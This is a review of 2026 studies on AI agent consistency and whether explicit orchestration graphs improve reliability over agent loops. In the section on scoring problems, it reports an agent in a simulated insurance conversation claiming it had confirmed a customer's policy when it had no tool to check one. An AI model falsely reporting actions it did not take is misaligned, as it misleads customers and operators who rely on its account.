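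Tests of more recent models mostly report whether runs succeed, not which steps they take. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks changed outcome between them, 15 from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. Over three rounds, the model passed 85.5 percent of tasks on average, but only 78.2 percent in all three.

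*PhysDesignBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on engineering problems. The average score barely changed across three runs, but scores on some individual design tasks varied considerably. A stable benchmark average is therefore of little use to an operator who needs one specific task done.

### Comparing actions from the same state

Once two runs diverge, the agent may face different situations at the same step number. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares actions only when runs reach an equivalent state, regardless of step number. In a simulated store, for example, two states are equivalent if the agent is on the same page with the same options selected and has already opened the same products.

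At each state, agreement is the share of pairs of runs that take the same action with the same arguments. In one household task, ten runs had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs, 20 agree, so the first state scores 0.44. All ten runs later reached a second countertop and took identical actions from there, so the remaining states score 1. Comparing the runs by step number would have counted many of those identical actions as different, because the runs that looked around first arrived later.

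To score a whole task, Ma and colleagues weight each state by the number of runs that reach it and divide by the total number of actions. A state that only one run reaches counts as zero.

They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with ten runs per task, and checked how well each measure separates tasks that usually succeed from tasks that usually fail. The result is the chance that a randomly chosen successful task scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their measure averaged 0.81, against 0.67 for Yagubyan's order agreement and 0.73 for argument agreement.

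Yagubyan found that argument agreement didn't predict success and concluded that variation in arguments was harmless. The newer result suggests that whether it is harmless depends on the tools. In the household tasks, "go to" made up 41 to 60 percent of all steps, and its argument determines where the agent goes. A graph that fixed the order as "go to, take, go to, put" would leave the most important choices to the model.

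### A genetics workflow and a brain scan

Sochat and Milroy (2026), in *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, asked a Gemini-based agent 21 times to find genetic variants in three DNA samples. The agent wrote its steps for Snakemake, a program that runs scientific workflows from rules with declared inputs and outputs. Twenty runs produced a workflow, each with 3 to 11 steps. The workflows had ten different layouts when compared by step name, but some of these differed only in the names the agent chose, and there were seven different sequences of operations.

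The results varied far less. Nineteen runs produced a usable list of variants, and 18 of those lists exactly matched the one from a handwritten workflow. The other list also matched until the run added a quality filter that removed 230 correct variants.

A medical imaging agent in *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) was much less reliable. It had to align two brain scans, which requires computing the alignment, applying it to the later scan, and overlaying the result on the earlier scan as a check. Only 3 of 10 runs on the same case completed this sequence. Some runs never made the overlay, and others overlaid a scan they hadn't aligned. When the agent instead had to outline a tumour, some runs marked large areas of healthy tissue and two produced no outline.

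The software may explain part of this contrast. In the genetics workflow, a sorting step can't run without a file of aligned DNA, so a run that skips alignment fails visibly. Imaging software will overlay scans whether or not they are aligned. The studies also use different measures, one of the final result and the other of the procedure.

### What a fixed graph would leave open

For the brain scans, a developer could write the three operations as a graph, with an arrow that passes the aligned scan to the overlay step. Every run would then complete the sequence or stop with an error. A graph would do little to make the tumour outlines more consistent, because those runs differed in the arguments the agent chose, namely the starting points and thresholds. A node called "outline the tumour" would still leave the model to choose those arguments.

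In the genetics study, Snakemake enforced the order of steps within each run, but the agent wrote new rules for every run, so the order still varied between runs. Saving and reusing one of the 18 successful workflows would have removed that variation.

A developer who wants identical results has to fix the arguments as well. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) turned repeated database questions into scripts and used a model only for requests that no script covered. Three of the four agents they tested reproduced their own output on 11 to 13 of 42 questions, and the fourth did so on 26. The scripts reproduced their output in all 456 repeats. Weber and Taneja report that the scripts did no worse than the agents they replaced.

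### Would fixing the order raise success?

Yagubyan also graded every run. Combinations of model and task with order agreement of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2 percent of the time, and the rest 61.2 percent. This difference does not by itself show that enforcing one order would bring the second group up to the first.

Part of this gap comes from the grading. A run that omits a necessary tool is graded as incorrect, and it also lowers order agreement with the runs that called that tool.

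Difficult or ambiguous tasks could also cause both inconsistency and failure. Suppose an agent always takes the same path on easy tasks and succeeds 90 percent of the time. On hard tasks it takes various paths and succeeds 60 percent of the time, whichever path it takes. Its success rate is then 30 points higher on the consistent tasks, about the gap Yagubyan found, but making it take the same path every time on hard tasks would not help. The study gives some reason to suspect this, because order agreement was 0.79 on deliberately vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", and 0.89 on the others. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found the most variation on complex tasks that span several applications.

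To check for difficulty, Mehta grouped the questions by average accuracy across all four models. Questions with an average of at least 80 percent were classed as "easy".

| Model | Accuracy with one or two sequences (%) | Accuracy with four or more (%) | Gap, all questions (points) | Gap, easy questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 60.3 | 26.1 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9 | 53.1 | 32.8 | 6.8 |
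| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 41.2 | 45.3 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3 | 64.7 | 17.6 | 11.2 |

The gap shrinks for every model and disappears for Claude, which got over 90 percent of the easy questions right either way. Difficulty therefore seems to explain much of the association. A weaker link remains for the other three models, but Mehta says the data can't establish cause.

A better test is to reduce the variation and see whether success rises. Mehta did this by lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero in a small test of 20 questions with five runs each. The average number of distinct sequences fell from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini, from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude and from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama, but accuracy did not change for any of the three. GPT-5 varied slightly less, and its accuracy fell from 87 to 85 percent. GPT-4o, an older model, did gain 9 points in a separate test. However, a temperature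 of zero favors the path the model was already likely to take, whereas a developer can choose one known to work.

Training for consistency also gives mixed results. Abichandani and colleagues rewarded small Qwen models for behaving similarly across runs and tested them on two benchmarks of tool-using assistants. Average progress rose in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and the relative variation in progress fell in seven. But in one combination, progress rose from 0.31 to 0.35 although a direct measure of disagreement between runs hardly changed, so greater consistency can't explain that gain. In another, variation fell by about a quarter, but the share of tasks the model fully solved dropped from 29.7 to 25.0 percent. On one task, the trained model failed more consistently.

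Agent runs can follow the same steps in the same order and still fail. In the simulated store, nearly every run searches, opens a product, chooses options and buys, yet the models in Ma and colleagues' tests succeeded only 40 to 44 percent of the time. Some tasks failed in all ten runs despite high agreement between the runs. If the Snakemake workflow with the extra filter became the fixed one, every run would lose the same 230 variants.

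When an agent's runs vary, one of them sometimes solves a hard task. Mehta found 69 cases in which a model took at least four different paths on a hard question, and in 27 of them at least one run got the right answer. Fixing the path in advance would help with those questions only if the developer happened to pick a good one.

The best evidence for fixing the order comes from tasks with a known procedure. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran 12 models three times each on 73 aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit. In 31 percent of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the required steps that the model omitted in failed runs were steps it performed in another run of the same task. The models could evidently do these steps but didn't always do them. A harness that enforced the checklist would prevent such omissions,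 but it wouldn't prevent a model from setting a control to the wrong value.

### Agreement as a warning

An operator can use disagreement between runs to spot doubtful answers, even if consistency doesn't cause success. Mehta tried accepting an answer only when three runs agreed on it. Accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points, to between 87 and 88 percent, for three of the four models, but the agents then answered only 54 to 62 percent of the questions. For Gemini, the gain was about one point. Taking the majority answer of three runs, without rejecting any questions, added at most two points.

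The filter triples the cost of each question and misses errors that the model repeats. Missing repeated errors limits the filter most for Claude, the steadiest model in the study. On 61 percent of the questions Claude got wrong, its ten runs had taken only one or two paths.

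## Whether explicit structure improves results

A fixed graph can be worth using just for the limits it enforces and the records it keeps, but those benefits don't mean the agent does its job better. People who think it does usually argue that code should hold long procedures because models lose track of them and code doesn't. Others argue that current models follow written procedures well, and that each external step can send the work down the wrong branch or hide something the model needs.

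Both arguments concern whether the model or the executor keeps track of the current step. Running steps in parallel is a separate benefit, and most of the studies below don't measure it.

### Not knowing a procedure and losing track of it

If a model misses a step that its prompt left out, adding the procedure to the prompt may be enough. If the prompt included the step and the model skipped it anyway, the case for enforcing the order in code is stronger.

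A large gain that Hu cites in favour of structure comes from telling the model what to do. *Routine* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models as an HR assistant at a company with more than 8,000 employees. The assistant had 25 tools, and each request took four to seven tool calls. The table shows how often each model made the right call with the right arguments.

| Model | Request only (%) | With a written procedure in the prompt (%) |
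|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | 41.1 | 96.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.9 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on this company's tasks | 90.2 | 95.5 |

The model had the procedure in its prompt and chose each call itself, like an agent loop with a written checklist, with no code enforcing the steps. GPT-4o's 55-point gain therefore comes from information about how the company does things. Without the procedure, models had no information that the company required steps such as permission checks, and they tended to leave them out. The last row supports this explanation, because a small model trained on 537 sample requests did well with no procedure in its prompt.

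The scoring also exaggerates the gain somewhat. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers while following these procedures, so a model that solved a request in another valid way lost marks.

In another respect, the test was too easy. Zeng and colleagues split 200 requests into 1,148 calls, an average of 5.7 per request, and tested each call separately with a correct history, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. If errors were independent, GPT-4o would complete about 80 percent of requests and the untrained Qwen3-14B only 35 percent. Code that enforced the order of calls could prevent many of the weaker model's mistakes.

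Newer models still skip steps they know, as in the cockpit emergencies described earlier, so the premise that models lose track is still partly true. But the jump from 41 to 96 percent isn't evidence for it.

### The same procedure in a prompt and in LangGraph

The best direct test of the argument against structure is *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026). It simulated customer-service conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet as the customer. Each condition had 200 conversations in each of three domains, for a total of 1,200.

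In one condition, the agent's prompt contained the whole procedure, and the model had to work out from the conversation which step it was on. In the other, a LangGraph program tracked the current node and gave the model only that node's instructions. At each decision point, an extra model call picked the branch.

| Domain | Nodes | Failures, prompt (%) | Failures, LangGraph (%) | Model calls, prompt | Model calls, LangGraph |
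|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 17.3 |

A Claude judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on several criteria. A conversation counted as a failure if it scored 3 or less for task success, meaning that the agent at best completed the middle stages without reaching a clear end. To check for bias, Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score all the conversations again. It also gave the prompt condition higher scores for task success, accuracy and consistency in every domain, but its scores for how natural the conversations sounded were almost the same across conditions.

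The prompt condition failed less often on the 55-node procedure than on the 14-node travel booking procedure, so these results show no sign that a longer procedure made the model lose track of the current step. But even the 55-node procedure is only about 4,000 tokens long, and a company manual of several hundred pages would be a harder test.

The LangGraph program kept track of the current node, but a model chose the next one. If the model misread the type of insurance claim at the start, the program would continue down the wrong branch. Even small error rates add up over a conversation. With six decision points, 97 percent accuracy at each, and no recovery from mistakes, 17 percent of conversations would go wrong. That happens to match the failure rate for insurance, but the paper doesn't report how accurate the routing was.

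Code doesn't lose track of where it is, but that helps little when only a model can tell what should happen next, as in a conversation where the next step depends on what the customer meant. In the bug fix, the next step can depend on the exit code of the tests, which a program reads without error. The LangGraph result is therefore weak evidence about graphs whose branches depend on values like that.

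The experiment also did not test parallel execution. The agents had no tools, and a conversation has only one next turn, so the ready set never held more than one step in either condition.

### Problems with the sample conversations and the scoring

Dennis and colleagues attribute the extra failures largely to the model seeing only one node at a time. Two of their three sample conversations don't support this. In the travel example, they say the LangGraph agent lost track of whether a budget of €2,600 was per person or for the whole group. But the simulated customer had first described the budget as "€2600 total for 4 people" and then changed its mind. In the Zoom example, both agents suggested checking the microphone permission. One customer found it switched off, which solved the problem, and the other replied that it was already on.

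The simulated customer makes up such details during the conversation. They should roughly even out over 200 conversations, so they don't undermine the overall failure rates, but they make the samples poor evidence about causes. The insurance sample fits the explanation better, because the LangGraph agent kept asking for information it already had and never reached a settlement.

The scores also measure how well a conversation went rather than whether the agent followed the rules. In the prompt condition's insurance conversation, which scored 5 for task success, the agent says it has confirmed the customer's policy, although it had no tool for looking one up. An insurer that forbids staff to discuss coverage before checking the policy would consider this a serious failure. A precondition in the harness could prevent it.

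The prompt condition cost more than the LangGraph condition, at 22 cents per insurance conversation compared with 17, because it sent the procedure again with every call. Prompt caching could reverse this. If the nine repeats of the 4,000-token procedure cost a tenth of the normal price, as in the earlier examples, the conversation would cost about 13 cents. The LangGraph condition would benefit less because its instructions differ from node to node.

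### When seeing less helps

Narrowing what a model sees can improve its accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues added one irrelevant procedure to the prompt alongside the right one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.3 to 76.6 percent. With four irrelevant procedures, it was 88.6 percent. They suggest that the model tries to combine two procedures but treats five as a list to choose from. A harness could avoid the problem by showing the model only one procedure, provided it picked the right one.

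Task-Decoupled Planning, the system in *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), hides much more from its models. A model splits the task into a DAG of subtasks. The models working on a subtask receive the results of its predecessors and their own history, but not the rest of the run. In a travel plan, for example, the models searching for hotels don't receive the steps of the flight search. If there is no return flight, the system replans only the flight subtask.

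The paper's best-known result is a reduction in tokens of up to 82 percent. This figure counts only output tokens on HotpotQA, and it compares the system with Plan-and-Act, another planning system, which revises one plan for the whole task. Li and colleagues also tested ReAct but don't report its token use, so the figure doesn't show a saving over an agent loop. The reduction didn't come from parallel execution, because the published algorithm works through the subtasks one at a time.

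For accuracy they do compare the system with ReAct, using the same models, tools and step limits:

| Test | Model | ReAct | Task-Decoupled Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correct answers out of 100 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72 | 73 |
| | GPT-4o | 73 | 69 |
| ScienceWorld, average reward | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 56.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 50.6 | 53.2 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints met (%) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.0 | 32.5 |
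| | GPT-4o | 15.0 | 20.0 |

Task-Decoupled Planning and ReAct performed about equally well on question answering and simulated science experiments. In travel planning, Task-Decoupled Planning met more of the hard constraints, such as budgets, but almost none of its plans met every requirement. With DeepSeek-V3.2, one plan out of 120 did, compared with none for ReAct.

Li and colleagues emphasise a different HotpotQA figure, accuracy among the questions a system answered, which is 85.9 percent for their system and 73.5 percent for ReAct with DeepSeek-V3.2. Their percentages imply that their system answered 85 questions and ReAct answered 98, with nearly the same number correct, although they say the gain doesn't come from answering selectively.

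Even so, the models lost little accuracy when given much less of the run. The LangGraph agents may have done worse because of how the task was divided. A flight search is fairly self-contained, while one turn of a conversation is hard to interpret without knowing where the conversation is heading.

Models find it difficult to divide a task well, and *Beyond Entangled Planning* relies on a model to do it. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) tested 14 models on the similar task of writing plans with explicit dependencies to answer questions about call-centre data. The models had persistent trouble giving each tool suitable instructions and including every tool a question needed. They did markedly better on short, simple plans.

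### What changes as models improve

Dennis and colleagues conclude that frontier models may have outgrown external scaffolding. The HR results fit part of this conclusion, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed written procedures almost perfectly and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on nearly half the calls. But Dennis and colleagues say orchestration may still help with smaller models, pipelines that use several models, and tools that change outside systems.

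But a better model also makes better routing decisions. In the calculation above, cutting the error rate at each decision point from 3 to 0.5 percent lowers the share of conversations that go wrong from 17 to 3 percent. Both designs would then fail less often, and the gap between them might become too small to matter. Better models therefore weaken both the argument that orchestration causes failures and the argument that it prevents them.

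People also give better models longer jobs. Anthropic added scripted workflows to Claude Code in 2026 partly because a model working through a long list may stop before the end. Models will need less structure over time only if their reliability improves faster than their jobs get longer, and none of these studies measures whether it does.

Some reasons for structure don't depend on how often models fail. If a company must never send a refund without approval, even a 0.5 percent failure rate is too high. Checking for approval in the harness adds almost no overhead, whether or not the agent uses a graph.

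### What a survey of 70 projects can support

Hu's position paper bases several design principles on a survey of open-source agents. A search of GitHub, curated lists and citations found 340 repositories, and filtering for duplicates, relevance and quality left 70. Hu classifies about 60 percent of them as agent loops.

That share seems roughly right for this sample, although the published list is inconsistent. Its heading gives the number of agent loops as 41, but the list contains 50 names. Eight of them also appear under other categories, even though the categories are supposed to be mutually exclusive. Removing those eight leaves the 42 that Hu reports. Of the 50 names, 21 contain "claw", as in the agent OpenClaw, so many of these projects may be variations on one design.

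The categories are debatable. Hu describes OpenAI's Codex as a state machine but leaves it off the list, while OpenAI's account of Codex begins with its agent loop. The survey also counts only what developers built, so it can't show whether loops are common because they work well or because they are easy to write. Hu estimates that a minimal version of the proposed graph design would take 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code, compared with 300 to 500 for a simple loop.

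Hu's main evidence about reliability is that failure loops, in which a system keeps trying to recover without progress, were frequent in 3 of 4 graph systems and 0 of 7 state machines. However, the published list has five graph systems and four state machines, a difference that matters with so few systems. If three of the 11 systems had frequent failure loops at random, all three would be graph systems 2.4 percent of the time. With the published list's counts, the probability is 12 percent.

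Hu acknowledges that the classification of failure loops was subjective and that other reviewers might disagree. More importantly, the finding compares graphs with state machines and gives no rate for agent loops, so it can't show that replacing a loop with a graph makes an agent more reliable. Hu uses it to argue for restricting what graphs can do, and if anything it suggests that graphs with too much freedom have their own problem.

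Hu also estimated from the survey that 30 to 40 percent of agent tasks contain some natural parallelism. This is a rough figure from manual inspection, but if it is about right, most tasks would run little or no faster with a larger ready set.

### The seven-group experiment

Hu proposes an experiment to measure what each part of the design contributes, but nobody has reported running it. It would run each of 50 tasks ten times in each of seven groups, for 3,500 runs in total, with the same model and tools throughout.

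| Group | Design | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Loop with planning prompts and self-reflection | Replans as it goes |
| G1 | Bare loop | Continues from the history |
| G2 | Loop with a planner | Continues or replans |
| G3 | Loop that has to follow its plan | Recovery built into the scaffold |
| G4 | Static graph with parallel steps | Retries only |
| G5 | Same graph | Retries and patches |
| G6 | Same graph | Retries, patches and replans |

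Each row is supposed to add exactly one feature to the row above, so that subtracting neighbouring scores gives that feature's effect. The comparison between G3 and G4 is meant to isolate the graph, but the two differ in the structure of the plan, the number of steps that may start at once, and the recovery method. If ten percent of tasks need a new approach after a failure, which G3 can find and G4 can't, G4 would score ten points lower even if the graph had no effect on success. Subtracting the scores would then wrongly count that drop as the graph's effect.

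It isn't clear what recovery G4 has. The table in Hu's paper lists only retries, while the text describes the group as having no recovery and, in the next sentence, unbounded recovery.

Hu also misreads the comparison between G0 and G1. G0 has planning prompts and self-reflection, which G1, the bare loop, lacks, so a lower score for G1 would only mean that those help. It would not show, as Hu says, that structure rather than information must be responsible for the later improvements.

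The limits on time and tokens would make the results even harder to interpret. Each run gets about ten minutes, so a faster graph could succeed more often just because it finishes in time. Each run also gets about 100,000 tokens, which the agent loop in the earlier token calculation would exceed on its thirteenth turn. Hu plans to record time and cost anyway, so it would be better to set generous limits and report time and cost separately from success.

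### What a clean comparison would need

The effect of parallel execution is fairly simple to measure by running the same graph with the same prompts and recovery rules, once with a single worker and once with as many as the graph can use. Any difference in time then comes from running steps together. The success rate should stay about the same. If it falls, parallel steps are probably interfering with each other, as two patches to the same file might.

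Measuring the effect of place-keeping takes four conditions, all with the same written procedure:

| Who tracks the current step | What the model sees | Tested by Dennis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The whole procedure | Yes |
| Model | Only the step it asks for | No |
| Code | The whole procedure, with the current step marked | No |
| Code | Only the current step | Yes |

Of the missing rows, the third would be the most useful. If its results were as good as the first row's, the LangGraph agents' main problem was probably that they saw only part of the procedure, and a developer could fix that by showing them all of it. If its results were as bad as the fourth row's, the main problem was more likely the routing. The tasks should include some branches that code can decide from a recorded value and others that a model has to interpret, with separate results for each kind.

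A comparison between an agent loop and a graph should let the loop make parallel tool calls. KAIJU's comparison did, but the two designs didn't use the same models. Both designs should have the same permission checks and the same effort put into their prompts, and the graph's time and cost should include planning. If a model writes the graph, the experiment should include a version with a correct graph written by hand, to separate bad planning from bad execution.

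Code should check the final state wherever possible and count forbidden or missing steps separately from success, because a model judge may overlook such errors, as in the insurance conversation.

The number of tasks matters more than the number of repeats per task. Suppose the true benefit of a graph varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 50 tasks, the average benefit would have a standard error of at least 2.8 points, so a real benefit of three points would be hard to detect. Running each task 100 times instead of ten wouldn't lower that minimum, but using 500 tasks would lower it to 0.9 points.
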